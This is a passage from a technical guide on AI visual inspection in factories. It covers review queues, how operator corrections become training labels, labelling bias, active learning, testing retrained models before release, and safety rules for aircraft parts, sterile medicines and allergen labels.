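The one-hour figure is a long-run average that would take weeks to develop. If each shift started with an empty bench, a reviewer who took 60 seconds per unit would have roughly 20 units waiting after eight hours. But about 30 flagged units arrive during a half-hour meal break. The faster reviewer clears that backlog in about an hour and a half, while the slower one gains only one unit an hour on the queue and could not clear it before the shift ended.

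Uneven review times also lengthen the queue. Bartolucci and Vivo use a standard formula for the wait before a review starts:

average wait = *ρ* / (1 − *ρ*) × (1 + *c*²) / 2 × average review time

Here *ρ* is the share of time that the reviewer is busy, and *c* is the standard deviation of review times divided by their average. The simple model above has *c* = 1. Suppose nine out of ten reviews take 20 seconds and the tenth takes four and a half minutes. The average review still takes 45 seconds, but the average time a unit spends at the station rises from 2.9 minutes to 4.7. If the reviewer passed every difficult unit to a technician after 20 seconds, the other units would leave the station after about 25 seconds on average. The technician would then have about 25 minutes of work an hour.

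Auditing passed units also adds to the queue. Inspecting 94 of them an hour for 5 seconds each keeps the faster reviewer busy 87% of the time instead of 74%, and raises the average wait for flagged units from about 2 minutes to 4. If the audit uses stored images, the operator can do some of it when no flagged units are waiting.

### Buffers, batches and extra reviewers

A buffer holds units until someone can review them. If the example line has 20 places, including the one for the unit under review, and reviews take 45 seconds, a newly flagged unit arrives when all the places are full about once in 28 hours. With 60-second reviews, this happens more than twice an hour, and even with 40 places it would happen about once an hour. With 89 flags an hour, any buffer eventually fills up because units arrive faster than the reviewer can clear them.

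The factory should decide in advance what happens when the buffer is full. On the example line, scrapping a flagged unit without a review costs about 17 euros on average, and passing it costs 32. If the product keeps, storing the unit and reviewing it at a quieter time is better than either.

Reviewing in batches can save handling time. An operator who collects a trolley of flagged units every half-hour might spend 5 seconds fetching and returning each one instead of 15. This would reduce the work from 44 minutes an hour to 34 and leave longer stretches for other jobs. But the line makes another 500 units between batches, and all of them could have the same fault. Batching is therefore safer for random faults than for faults that come from a machine or a bad delivery, unless software also detects runs of flags.

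A second reviewer reduces the delay far more than a bigger buffer does, but would be idle about half the time. The factory can avoid some of this idle time by having a repair worker join the station whenever, say, ten units are waiting. Two neighbouring lines can also share a queue. If each line has 59 flags an hour and one reviewer who takes 60 seconds per flag, combining the queues reduces the average time a unit spends at the station from 60 minutes to 30 without extra staff.

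Fewer false alarms would help just as much. If a screening step removed 40% of them, the target that Pfab and Rothering set for circuit boards, the slower reviewer's average would fall from one hour to about 3 minutes.

### The temptation to approve flags faster

An operator with a long queue can easily shorten it by checking each item less carefully. Cutting each review from 60 seconds to 45 reduces the average time an item spends at the station from an hour to 3 minutes. Because most flags are false, hurried approvals are usually right, so neither the operator nor the supervisor is likely to notice any harm.

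Bartolucci and Vivo show that a reviewer might do this without being careless. Every minute spent on one item delays all those behind it, so a sensible reviewer checks less as the queue grows. In their model, a reviewer passes an item unchecked if its risk of error is below

*θ* / (*κK*)

where *θ* is the cost of using a unit of the reviewer's time when others are waiting, *κ* measures how quickly checking reduces the risk, and *K* is the loss from an error that gets through. Items above this cut-off get a check, but a shorter one as *θ* rises. For example, if every 15 seconds of checking halves the remaining risk, then doubling *θ* takes 15 seconds off each check.

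The model also predicts that people check less when risky items become more common, because these items take longer and lengthen the queue. In one example, the cut-off above which people check an item rose from a risk of 10.6% to 32.9%. The average flag on the example line has a 16% chance of being genuine, so it would be checked under the first cut-off but not the second. The model's calculations use invented inputs and concern office work such as insurance claims and computer code. Bartolucci and Vivo did not observe any inspectors. A factory can look for the effect by comparing how many seeded defects its operators catch when the queue is short and when it is long.

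Hurrying reviews is a poor way to save money. At 0.50 euros for a 45-second review, a reviewer costs 40 euros an hour. A second reviewer on the example line would cover that cost by preventing a drop of just over two percentage points in the share of genuine flags that operators recognise.

Software can reduce the pressure by sending fewer units for review when the queue is long, so that operators can give each one their full attention. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, prove that in their model the best cut-off for human review rises with the backlog. They also find that the cut-off should usually fall when the AI becomes less reliable, even though this lengthens the queue. However, if the example line passed the 41 lowest-scoring flags an hour without review, about one more defective unit an hour would get through, a considerable risk that makes reduced review suitable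 for a busy quarter of an hour but not for a whole shift.

Wang and Rachev also show that adjusting the cut-off stops working when items that must be reviewed for safety arrive faster than the reviewers can handle them. Any cut-off will then either let the queue grow or let unsafe items through, so the factory needs more reviewers or fewer items. On the example line with 89 flags an hour, one reviewer could just keep up at 902 units an hour, but the line would have to slow to about 665 units an hour to bring the average time at the station back to 3 minutes.

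### What companies report

GE Appliances estimates that each percentage point of improvement in manufacturing performance saves it $1.5 million to $2 million a year, Good told NPR. The company has not published how many points it gained from AI inspection. Based on its own figures for halted lines, about 4,000 to 8,900 needless 45-second stops a year would cancel the saving from one point.

The staffing figures are even harder to interpret. GE Appliances added more than 600 jobs at the Georgia plant in a $180 million expansion and more than tripled its use of robots there, according to PYMNTS's *800 AI Agents Now Run GE Appliances’ Factory Floor*. NPR reports that the company moves workers to other tasks when one part of a plant needs fewer of them. According to IndustryWeek's *GE Appliances Practices Lean Technology Strategy* (2025), the plant had also redesigned a range that was more than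 30 years old and the lines that make it. New products, robots and buildings could account for the extra jobs even if AI inspection contributed nothing. PYMNTS also reports that employees can now review a full shift's data in minutes instead of hours, but this mainly concerns production management.

The manufacturer HITI in Hanoi reported that an AI vision system cut inspection time from 20 seconds to 5 and raised the accuracy of defect detection from 95% to 99%. The system was piloted under a programme of the International Labour Organization (ILO), which published the results in *When AI meets decent work*. These are before-and-after figures from the organisation that ran the programme, and a single accuracy figure cannot show whether missed defects or false alarms fell. The Silverline trial, in which checking a cooker hood took 21 seconds less, was also a before-and-after comparison, and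 other changes were made to the station at the same time.

Zhao's account in Food Manufacture is more persuasive about the drawbacks, because a seller has little reason to exaggerate them. Zhao warns that an oversensitive system rejects good products along with bad ones, that collecting samples to train the AI can take months, and that an expert has to monitor it frequently afterwards. A factory that counts only the inspectors it no longer needs will leave out the work of training and monitoring the system.

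### What researchers have measured

The best measurements of staffing and productivity cover AI in manufacturing generally. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) used detailed US Census Bureau data for 2017 and 2021 and found that productivity fell significantly after firms introduced industrial AI. It recovered only later, when early adopters that had survived the initial decline grew faster on average. Adopters also had more half-finished goods in their factories, bought more robots and cut staff.

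The growing stock of half-finished goods could come from flagged units waiting for review, but it could equally come from reorganising production, and the study does not examine inspection separately. The data also end in 2021, before today's models. The study's clearest lesson for an inspection line is that a trial of a few weeks may measure only the initial losses.

A more recent study, *Productivity Dynamics of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, covers workers in the Japanese machinery industry. At the end of 2025, 34% of them used AI, most often in research and development, and the average productivity effect among users was 4%. The effect was larger among those who had used AI longer, perhaps because they had learned to use it well or because those who benefited most had kept using it. Neither study supports a forecast that AI inspection will cut a factory's staff by a particular amount.

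The evidence on scrap is more direct but narrower. In a test, Bosch's written rules, described earlier, saved most of the good injector needles that its AI models would otherwise have rejected, but the test did not measure the factory's output.

### When throughput rises or falls

Faster inspection raises a line's output only if inspection was the slowest step. A station that takes 5 seconds per item, as at HITI, can handle 720 items an hour instead of 180. But if another machine on the line can make only 240, output rises from 180 to 240 and the station's remaining capacity goes unused. Inspection can also limit the line. *DVQI*'s 20 seconds per board allows 180 boards an hour, so a faster line would need a second inspection machine or would have to slow down.

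Human review can give a factory more units to sell. On the example line, reviewing flagged units instead of scrapping them all saves 47 good units an hour, which raises output by about 5%. This gain depends on reviewers checking units beside the line, faster than they are flagged. It disappears if every flag stops the belt, or if the buffer fills up and the line has to wait.

Output can also fall when people spend less time on each item. In Bartolucci and Vivo's main example, a task takes an hour by hand and an average of 51 minutes with AI, but some of the AI's errors get past the check and need long repairs later. Unless the team is already busy more than about 76% of the time, tasks wait longer with the AI than without it. A factory whose operators also repair returned products could see the same effect, so it should time both repairs and reviews before deciding how many people to move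 elsewhere.

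## Turning corrections into labels and retraining the AI

Operators' corrections can help engineers build a better AI, which would shorten the review queue without extra staff. Each correction identifies an image the AI may have misjudged. But operators make mistakes too, and at a review station they correct only the AI's false alarms.

### From override to label

Suppose the AI on the example line flags a unit for a dark line near its edge, but the operator passes it because the dark line is a harmless mould mark. The station stores this decision with the photograph and the AI's score and version. Klein (2026), in *Automated Visual Inspection*, recommends also keeping the highlighted region, the corrected label, any comment and what finally happened to the unit.

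The operator enters the reason, "mould mark", and outlines the line in the photograph. The outline is useful because the photograph might also show a scratch. If the factory labelled the whole image "good", the AI would learn that the scratch was acceptable too.

A second inspector then judges the photograph without seeing the AI's verdict or the first inspector's. If the two inspectors agree, a quality engineer approves the label. If they disagree, an expert decides. Engineers add the approved photograph to the training set, retrain the AI, test the new version against the old one, and release it if it passes.

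PatchCore keeps a memory of good parts, so engineers can add the patches showing the mould mark to it. Later units with a similar mark then get lower anomaly scores. But if the mark was really a crack, the same change would help similar cracks pass.

Some corrections should lead to a repair instead of retraining. Oppermann and colleagues propose a timeline showing when operators overrode the AI. If most of a week's overrides came on one morning, engineers should check the lamps and the material before they change the model.

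### Why an override is only evidence

Suppose, as before, that the operator on the example line recognises 90% of defective units and wrongly rejects 5% of good ones. Of the 59 units flagged each hour, the operator passes about 48, including one defective unit, and rejects about 11, including 2.5 good ones. So 2% of the "good" labels and 22% of the "defective" labels are wrong.

The wrong "good" labels may still do more harm, because they put a tenth of the genuine defects the AI flagged among the examples of good units, and the line has few defects for the AI to learn from.

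The circuit-board data from Rao and colleagues show a similar error rate for "defective" labels, since a second operator using a microscope overturned about a fifth of them. The second operator did not examine the pins that the first had called good, so nobody knows how many real faults the first one missed. Rao and colleagues also trained a model to predict the first operator's labels, but a model that matched every label would repeat all of that operator's mistakes.

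At five seconds per stored photograph, an inspector could give a second opinion on all 59 flagged units from an hour's production in about five minutes.

A factory with many old labels can start by rechecking those that differ from the AI's predictions. For *A Dataset and Baseline for Deep Learning-Based Visual Quality Inspection in Remanufacturing* (2025), researchers photographed used gearbox parts, trained a model on their own labels, and then rechecked by hand the borderline images and those where the model's prediction differed from the label. *WeVisOne-VL* (2026), which describes a general vision model, sets a sensible rule that a disagreement with the model starts an investigation, and the label changes only after a person has reviewed it.

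If even this is too much work, *Impact of Gold-Standard Label Errors on Evaluating Performance of Deep Learning Models*, a study of eye screening, recommends rechecking about 5% of the disputed images. Neither method finds images that the label and the AI both get wrong in the same way, so the factory should also recheck a random sample of undisputed images.

### Measuring agreement between inspectors

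Suppose two inspectors separately judge the same 100 images:

| | Second inspector: defective | Second inspector: good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First inspector: defective | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| First inspector: good | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 80 images, but some of that agreement could be luck. Each inspector called 30% of the images defective. If they had picked those images at random, both would have said "defective" for 9% of the images (0.3 × 0.3) and "good" for 49% (0.7 × 0.7), so they would have agreed on 58%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining 42% they achieved:

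kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

Kappa depends heavily on the share of images that show defects. Take two inspectors who each catch 90% of defects and wrongly reject 5% of good units, with independent errors. On a set of images that is half defective, they agree 86% of the time and their kappa is 0.72. On ordinary output from the example line, where 1% of units are defective, the same inspectors agree 90% of the time but their kappa is only 0.13. A factory that wants to follow kappa over time should keep the share of defects the same in every test set.

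Inspectors may also disagree about where a defect is. A common measure of agreement is the area where their two outlines overlap, divided by the total area the outlines cover. *KαLOS finds Consensus* (2026) presents a method for measuring agreement on both location and type.

For *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026), a dataset of damage to bridges and other structures, several non-experts labelled the same images. When they marked the same defect, their outlines matched fairly well, scoring 68%, but their agreement on which defects to mark scored only 25%. Drawing the outlines more carefully would not have helped much, because the labellers mostly disagreed about whether there was a defect at all.

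*On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) points out that differences between observers often reflect real uncertainty in the image, which is different from a wrong label. Low agreement therefore does not necessarily mean someone was careless.

### Defect catalogues and expert decisions

A defect catalogue gives inspectors a shared standard. For each type of fault, it shows photographs of acceptable, borderline and unacceptable examples, with size limits for each part of the product. It should also cover harmless marks, such as the cleaning stains and small oil residues that counted as good in the gearbox study.

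Written limits alone are not enough for some products. Klein, whose company Zetamotion supplies inspection systems, gives the example of asphalt roof shingles, which are uneven by design. Normal texture can look like a patch where the surface granules have come off, so inspectors need to see many examples of both.

In a calibration session, inspectors label the same images separately, compare their answers and discuss the ones they disagreed on. They add any case the catalogue doesn't settle. The factory should then measure kappa again on new images, since inspectors may remember the answers to the old ones.

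Klein suggests starting with a majority vote and sending difficult cases to technical review. A majority vote works badly when most voters lack the necessary knowledge, and *Cracks in the Foundation* reports that it could not replace expertise. The researchers instead gave an outside firm detailed guidelines and sent back any batch with an error rate above 10%.

Another solution is to have one person label everything. *Design of lightweight metal surface defect detection technology for YOLOv7-tiny* did this when it relabelled two public metal defect datasets, to avoid differences between labellers. However, this also repeats that person's mistakes throughout the data.

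Experts disagree as well. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) reports that a radiologist and two trainees graded 50 knee X-rays for arthritis without seeing each other's grades or the existing labels. Their agreement on whether arthritis was present, measured with a version of kappa for three people, was only 0.38. After a meeting to settle disagreements, they classed 23 of the 50 images as indeterminate, although the public database had labelled every one as either healthy or diseased.

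A factory could likewise add a "borderline" label. Engineers might leave these images out of training, but they should keep them in at least some tests, because otherwise the AI would look more reliable than it is. When Baltay and colleagues excluded the indeterminate X-rays, even the experts' kappa rose to 0.52.

### Labels that copy the AI's mistakes

Labelling goes faster if people only have to confirm or correct the AI's suggestion. In *Efficient Semi-Automated Material Microstructure Analysis Using Deep Learning* (2026), for example, users correct the AI's outlines of defects in 3D-printed metal instead of drawing their own. The drawback is that people tend to accept what the AI suggests.

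Schmarje, Grossmann and colleagues (2023), in *Label Smarter, Not Harder*, measured this tendency on four sets of ambiguous images. Showing people a proposed label raised the share who chose it by about 5 percentage points on two sets, 6 on a third and 12 on the fourth, which showed mouse bones. They found that a simple formula describes the effect quite well:

chance of accepting a label = *δ* + (0.99 − *δ*) × chance of choosing it unaided

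Here *δ* measures the pull of the suggestion. It was 0.10 for a set of everyday images and 0.36 for the mouse bones. Suppose that 30% of inspectors would wrongly call a mark a scratch without help. If the AI suggests "scratch", the formula gives 37% with the weaker pull and 55% with the stronger one. At 55%, the wrong label has a majority, and a vote among several inspectors would confirm the AI's mistake.

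Agreement between people who saw the same suggestion is weak evidence that a label is correct. *JABER* (2026) makes the same point about biases that people and AI share. *KαLOS finds Consensus* excludes datasets labelled with automatic proposals from its analysis of location for a similar reason.

Copied errors also do more damage than random ones. In *Unification of Closed-Open Industrial Detection Scenarios* (2026), adding 5% random errors to the training labels lowered a defect detector's average precision, a score from 0 to 1, by only 0.006. Random errors vary and partly cancel out, but copied errors repeat the same mistakes, so the next version of the AI learns them as a rule.

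*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) suggests which mistakes people are likely to leave in place. In the study, 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. They corrected 82% of wrong-digit errors, but only 31% of errors they could recognise only by applying the written rules. An inspector might similarly notice that the AI has labelled a dent as a scratch, but miss that it has passed a scratch slightly over the size limit.

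Half of the participants in the experiment also had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's. They made fewer corrections, both right and wrong, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. A bonus for accuracy made no difference. On a review screen where "good" takes one click but "defective" also requires a fault type and an outline, the extra work could push operators towards passing units. The factory can avoid this by having someone else add the details later.

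Outlines need a separate check. *Aligning Object Detector Bounding Boxes with Human Preference* (2024) describes experiments in which people approved boxes that overlapped poorly with the objects they were supposed to mark.

Biased labels can make an AI seem more helpful than it is. Baltay and colleagues had 51 school students judge the 50 X-rays with and without an AI trained on labels from the same public database. With the AI's help, the students' accuracy rose from 60.4% to 65.3% when scored against the database labels. It rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, a gain that could be due to chance, when scored against the expert panel's labels for the 27 images the panel could classify. The smaller number of images explains part of the difference, and the panel's labels are not certain either. But a factory that tests an AI on labels made with the AI's help risks the same inflated result.

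The surest way to keep the AI's output from biasing labels is to have a second inspector label at least a sample of images without seeing it. Comparing the two sets of labels also shows how strong the bias is. Schmarje and colleagues can then correct for it by applying their formula in reverse, though this removed only 20 to 65% of the bias.

*Annotating Ambiguous Images* (2023) advises against showing suggested labels where bias matters unless they make labelling about three times as fast. Correcting the bias requires extra labels, and a smaller speed-up doesn't save enough time to collect them. A speed-up that large is far from certain, since *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* found no significant difference in time between AI-assisted and manual labelling of 36 pairs of eye images.

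Inspectors can also get help that doesn't come directly from the AI's verdict. *Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence Architecture for Industry 5.0 Applications* (Rožanec, Novalija and colleagues, 2022) describes experiments in which people labelling images of Philips shaver logos were shown the most similar image that already had a label. Labelling took 30% longer, but the share of "defective" labels that were correct tripled and the number of overlooked defects fell by more than 80%. These gains are promising but uncertain, because only a few people took part and an old label can also mislead.

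A fall in corrections is hard to interpret. Klein reports that inspectors at Aviation Glass, which makes glass for aircraft interiors, gave less feedback over time, and attributes this to the AI having learned from their earlier comments. The inspectors could also have become used to its mistakes. Blind second labels would distinguish the two explanations.

### Defects that never get a label

In an eight-hour shift, the example line makes 80 defective units. The AI flags 76 of them and the operator confirms about 68, which become labelled examples of defects. The four that the AI missed get no label. Even after a year of retraining on flagged units, the AI might become excellent at recognising mould marks but still miss the same faint cracks.

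Automatically labeling every passed unit "good" would be worse. Only four of the roughly 7,500 labels from each shift would be wrong, but they would be on units with the defects the AI most needs to learn, and training on them would teach it to keep passing those defects.

When a model's own score determines which cases people check, a wrong low score may never be corrected. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) discusses this as the "selective-labels problem". In a simulation in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026), a model learned over eight rounds from the errors an automatic checker had rejected. Errors the checker accepted never entered the training data, and some persisted to the end. They disappeared only when a perfect checker labeled every item.

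A factory cannot label every unit, but the audit sample described earlier gives each one some chance of being checked. At CERN, Grönroos and colleagues intend to use the inspectors' verdicts, including those on the added unflagged photographs, for retraining as well as monitoring. If operators audit one passed unit in ten, engineers can count each audited image ten times in training so that it also represents the nine that nobody checked.

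Collecting examples of missed defects is slow because audits find so few. Engineers can add to them by making altered copies. At CERN, Grönroos and colleagues turned 1,465 image patches with defects into 8,790 by rotating them, flipping them and changing their brightness. Altered copies help the AI recognise a known crack from another angle, but they don't include kinds of fault that nobody has found yet. Engineers can find examples of those in stored photographs of units that failed a later test or that customers returned.

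Training only on flagged units also makes the AI overestimate how common defects are, since 16% of flagged units are defective but only 1% of all units are. *Active Learning under Simulated Class Imbalance and Label Shift* (2026) tested this kind of mismatch on images of potatoes. It used the F1 score, which is high only if a model finds most defects and raises few false alarms. For a model used on images with 5% defects, choosing training images from a pool with 25% defects lowered the score by up to 6.7%, and choosing them from a pool with only defects lowered it by up to 51.6%. A factory that keeps only images of defective units to save storage space may therefore get a worse AI when it retrains, and should also keep a random selection of images of good units.

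### Active learning at Philips

Active learning uses the model to choose which unlabelled images a person should label next. The simplest method picks the images with the least certain predictions. Another, query by committee, trains several models and picks the images on which their predictions differ most. Either method can select images from a stored collection or decide whether to request a label for each image as it arrives from the line.

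In *Active Learning for Automated Visual Inspection of Manufactured Products* (2021), Trajkova, Rožanec and colleagues tested these methods on 3,518 images of Philips shaver logos. Some logos were good, some were printed twice and some had small gaps. Five types of model started with about 2,800 labelled images and drew on a further 350. Most improved slightly as they received more labels, but the improvement was not statistically significant with any method.

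The models began with 80% of the images, so they may have had little left to learn. The paper concludes that active learning reduces labelling without harming performance, but its results are better evidence that the last few hundred labels added little to performance, however the researchers chose them.

In the 2022 study that also tested calibration, Rožanec and colleagues started with half of the images and selected more for people to label from about 1,050 others. They scored each model by how reliably it ranked images of one class above the rest, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Labelling the images with the most uncertain predictions led to slightly higher scores than labelling random ones. The average rose from 0.859 in the first quarter of the labelling to 0.869 in the last, compared with 0.843 to 0.861 for random images.

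More correct labels do not guarantee a better model. One of the five model types got slightly worse, even though the researchers assumed that every human label was correct.

Rožanec and colleagues also let the software label images itself when it was at least 95% confident, which produced the 3 to 4% saving in manual labelling mentioned earlier. About 97% of these automatic labels were correct. When they raised the threshold to 99%, the software labelled no images.

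### Newer methods for choosing images

*FuDU* (2026), a method that selects images as they arrive from a line, found 99.3% of defects after learning from only 15.4% of the samples. This looks far better than the 3 to 4% at Philips, but the two results are not directly comparable. The Philips figure counts images that software labelled in place of a person, while FuDU leaves most images unlabelled because the model can do without them. Factories produce far more images than anyone could label, so FuDU's figure is more relevant to most of them.

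Labelling fewer images does not help if the method leaves out defective parts, and both Philips papers warn that active learning can do this. It selects images the model is unsure about, so it will not select a hairline crack that the model confidently passes. Prasad and Sharma (2026), in *Hard to See, Hard to Label*, describe the same weakness with small, faint defects in thin films. Their method also considers how hard an image is to reproduce and whether the selection covers all known categories, and it found more of the rare classes than standard methods did. *Exploring Active Learning for Semiconductor Defect Segmentation* (2025) likewise gives priority to images with rare defects.

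These methods help most with rare defects the factory already knows about. For unknown defects, the factory still needs some images chosen at random. If inspectors on the example line had time to label 200 stored images a week, they might choose 100 that the AI is unsure about, 50 that differ most from the training images and 50 random ones from passed units.

### Testing a retrained AI before release

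Retraining an AI to recognise new defects can make it worse at recognising old ones, and its average score may not show this. The next table gives invented results for an AI retrained to recognise blisters in a coating.

| Defect type | Test images | Found by old version | Found by new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scratches | 100 | 96 | 97 |
| Cracks | 100 | 95 | 85 |
| Smudged print | 100 | 94 | 96 |
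| Blisters (new) | 100 | 40 | 90 |
| All | 400 | 325 (81%) | 368 (92%) |

The new version finds 11 percentage points more defects overall but misses three times as many cracks. If cracks are dangerous, the factory should not release it.

To check whether such a drop is more than chance, engineers can look at the images on which the two versions differ. Suppose the old version found 12 cracks that the new one missed, and the new one found two that the old one missed. If both were equally good at finding cracks, a split at least that uneven would occur about 1% of the time.

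The test images must be new to the AI. *WeVisOne-VL* keeps a fixed set of images for testing and does not use them to train the AI or choose the threshold. It also keeps near-identical images in the same set, so that the AI is not tested on a near-copy of an image it was trained on. On a production line, this means that all photographs of the same unit belong in the same set. Inspectors should label the test images without seeing the AI's output.

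The set should contain every known type of defect, including overlooked ones found through audits and returns, and plenty of good units with harmless marks. It also needs images from the most recent weeks, because the circuit-board models described earlier passed a random test and then failed on later production. Engineers should add new faults as they appear but keep the old ones, even those that have not occurred for a year.

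Retraining changes the AI's scores, so the old threshold may be too strict or too lenient for the new version. Engineers should choose a new threshold using separate images and keep it unchanged once the test begins. They can then set a limit on missed defects of each type and another on false alarms, and reject any version that exceeds any limit. A hundred images per defect type can reveal a large decline in detection but not a small one.

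A version that passes can then run in the background while the old one still makes the decisions. Klein recommends such a trial across different batches, lighting conditions, line speeds and camera settings. If the two versions disagreed on 2% of the example line's units, an inspector would judge 160 photographs per shift, which would take about 13 minutes. Units that both versions pass would still need an audit.

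Klein also argues that updates should be reversible. The factory should keep the old version of the AI, its threshold and its training data so that it can restore them within minutes if the new version starts missing defects.

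## Product safety, worker safety and the law

Restoring an earlier version of the AI protects only the units made afterwards. Defective units that have already shipped, such as cracked brake discs, can still injure the people who use them. The inspection station can also injure the people who work at it. These dangers need separate precautions because preventing one doesn't prevent the other. For example, a robot arm can crush an inspector's hand even if the AI finds every defect.

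### Stricter rules for critical defects

Quality engineers commonly call a defect critical if it could injure someone, major if it stops the product from working, and minor if it is something like a light scratch. So far, every escape on the example line has cost 200 euros, whatever the defect. A second inspection of the units that the AI passes is worthwhile only if an escape costs more than about 1,050 euros, or about 3,100 if the second inspector also scraps 5% of the good units. A serious injury costs far more, so a product that could have critical defects generally needs a second check on every unit.

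That check should not rely on the same photograph. A leak test, for example, can reveal a crack that the camera cannot detect, and it does not become less reliable when leaks are rare, as an inspector does.

Flagged units also need a stricter rule, because one mistaken override can release a dangerous unit. Suppose one in ten defective units on the example line has a critical defect, so the line produces one such unit an hour. The next table compares three procedures over an eight-hour shift.

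| Procedure | Critical defects the AI passes | Critical defects people clear | Total escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operator can release a flagged unit | 0.40 | 0.76 | 1.16 |
| Two people must agree to release it | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| Two people must agree, and the AI has a lower threshold for critical defects | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.37 |

Each person inspects without seeing the other's verdict and recognises 90% of the defects. Their errors have a correlation of 0.3, as used earlier. Either person can reject a unit alone. The lower threshold raises the AI's detection rate for critical defects from 95% to 99%.

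The extra work is modest. If a tenth of flags are for possible critical defects, the second person checks about five units an hour, or about 14 at the lower threshold, which takes 11 minutes. But even under the strictest procedure, a dangerous unit gets through about once every three shifts, so this line would still need an independent test.

A separate threshold for critical defects requires an AI that can distinguish them from minor ones. An anomaly detector gives only one score, so engineers would have to lower its threshold for the whole unit, or at least for the areas where a fault would be dangerous.

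### Aircraft parts

In July 1996, a fan hub in an engine of a Delta Air Lines MD-88 broke during take-off at Pensacola, Florida, and the debris killed two passengers. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Delta's inspection, which used a fluorescent dye to reveal cracks, had missed a detectable fatigue crack. The board also blamed insufficient redundancy in the inspection programme. People carried out the inspection without AI, but the accident shows why one check is not enough for a part whose failure can kill.

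Maintenance shops inspect engine blades several times. As Aust and colleagues describe, inspectors first look into the assembled engine through a borescope, a camera on a thin probe. They check the blades again after taking the engine apart, after repairs, and during reassembly in case any were damaged in transit. An AI trained on photographs of blades could look for nicks, dents and tears at any of these stages. Using the same AI at every stage would add little redundancy, since it would tend to miss the same faint damage each time.

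A person would still have to examine the cleaned blade, measure any damage against the engine maker's limits, and decide whether to repair or scrap it. The shop should not count an AI's "good" rating of a dirty blade as one of the checks unless tests show that the AI judges dirty blades much more accurately than the inspectors in Aust and colleagues' experiment did.

Under US airline rules, mechanics may not inspect their own work when the airline must designate the inspection as essential to safety. On these inspections, only the inspection unit's supervisors, or a manager responsible for both inspection and maintenance, may overturn an inspector's decision. A factory could apply the same limit on overrides to an AI's critical flags, so that a production supervisor who is behind schedule cannot clear them.

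Evidence of performance has to cover small defects separately. A single figure can mislead, because an AI could find 95% of all cracks by catching every long one and missing most of the short ones. Aust and colleagues note that aviation studies commonly plot the chance of detection against defect size. A common target is the crack size that an inspection finds at least 90% of the time, with 95% confidence. Finding 29 out of 29 separate cracks of that size would demonstrate this, by the calculation used earlier for the injector needles.

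### Injectable medicines

On a line that fills vials, an AI looks for particles in the liquid, cracked glass and badly fitted stoppers. Under Annex 1 of the EU's good manufacturing practice (GMP) guidelines, which covers sterile medicines, manufacturers should inspect every filled container of an injectable medicine. An automatic method should detect known defects at least as well as manual inspection does. Manufacturers should also test the equipment with representative defects before start-up and at intervals during each batch. Running seeded defects past the camera, which was only good advice for the example line, is therefore an official expectation here.

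People still track the number of rejects of each type and investigate unusual results, and anyone who inspects by hand should requalify at least once a year. A "Qualified Person", a role defined in EU medicines law, must certify each batch before sale, and no AI can take over that responsibility.

A new annex on AI would add more detailed rules. The European Commission and PIC/S, an international group of medicine inspectorates, consulted on a draft in 2025. The draft drew about 1,300 comments, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. The European Medicines Agency expected a final text by the end of 2026, but the annex was still a draft on 4 November. Companies have to follow the existing annex on computerised systems until the new one takes effect, as the software company Scilife explains.

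Under PIC/S's draft *Annex 22*, a manufacturer would set the pass mark before testing the AI. The mark would have to be at least as high as the performance of the process the AI replaces, so the manufacturer would have to measure how well its inspectors do now. It could set different pass marks for different types and severities of defect. Specialists would verify the labels on the test images, and the final test could not normally include vials used in training. Reviewers would also check, for example with heatmaps, that the AI had based its verdicts on relevant features.

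Matching the old process is a low standard where people inspect badly. If inspectors find 85% of a certain kind of particle, a test in which an AI catches all of 19 different contaminated vials is enough to show with 95% confidence that it does better. To show a detection rate above 99% with the same confidence, the AI would have to catch all of 299 vials. For a particle that could seriously harm a patient, the manufacturer should choose the higher standard.

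The draft covers only AI that stays fixed during use and always gives the same output for the same image. For critical uses, it would rule out AI that keeps learning from operators' corrections, and probably the shaver line's Bayesian classifier, which varies its settings at random. Manufacturers could still retrain the AI, but they would have to assess each new version and justify any decision not to retest it. The EMA is reconsidering the exclusion of adaptive and probabilistic models, according to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*.

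The draft's most debatable provision lets a manufacturer test an AI less thoroughly if a person makes the final decision. The manufacturer would then have to monitor that person's performance and keep records, and might have to review every output. This is a poor trade-off on a fast line, because people are bad at finding rare defects and reviewing every output would amount to a full manual inspection.

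Reviewers who check items one at a time can also miss a pattern. Sachin Bhandari, the consultant who wrote the Pharmaceutical Online column, describes a client whose AI graded the seriousness of production incidents. Each grade looked reasonable, and quality staff approved them all. They did not notice until they compared several months of results that the AI never graded an incident at a packaging site as high-risk. It had learned from a site that made sterile products, so it looked for words such as "sterile". The example did not involve images, but an AI that inspects images of vials could fail in the same way when the vials come from a new supplier.

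### Allergen statements on food labels

A perfectly printed food label can still be dangerous if it leaves out an allergen. If someone loads a roll of labels for plain biscuits on a line making peanut biscuits, an AI that checks only for smudges and crooked labels will pass them all. To catch the mistake, the system has to read the product name, the allergen statement or a code on the label and compare it with the approved design for the product being made.

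This comparison works only if people confirm that the approved design matches the current recipe and select the right product in the software. If a supplier added milk powder to an ingredient and nobody updated the design, the AI would accept the old allergen statement. If the operator selects plain biscuits by mistake, the AI will approve plain biscuit labels on the wrong product and flag the correct ones. A second person should check the selection against the food and the production order whenever the line changes product.

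If a roll of labels carries the wrong allergen statement, every pack labelled from it is dangerous, and a line running at 1,000 packs an hour produces 500 of them in half an hour. Inspecting many packs does not help if the AI misreads them all in the same way. When the AI flags a possible wrong allergen statement, the line should stop, and the factory should hold everything packed since the last successful check. A single operator should not be able to dismiss the alarm for the whole run.

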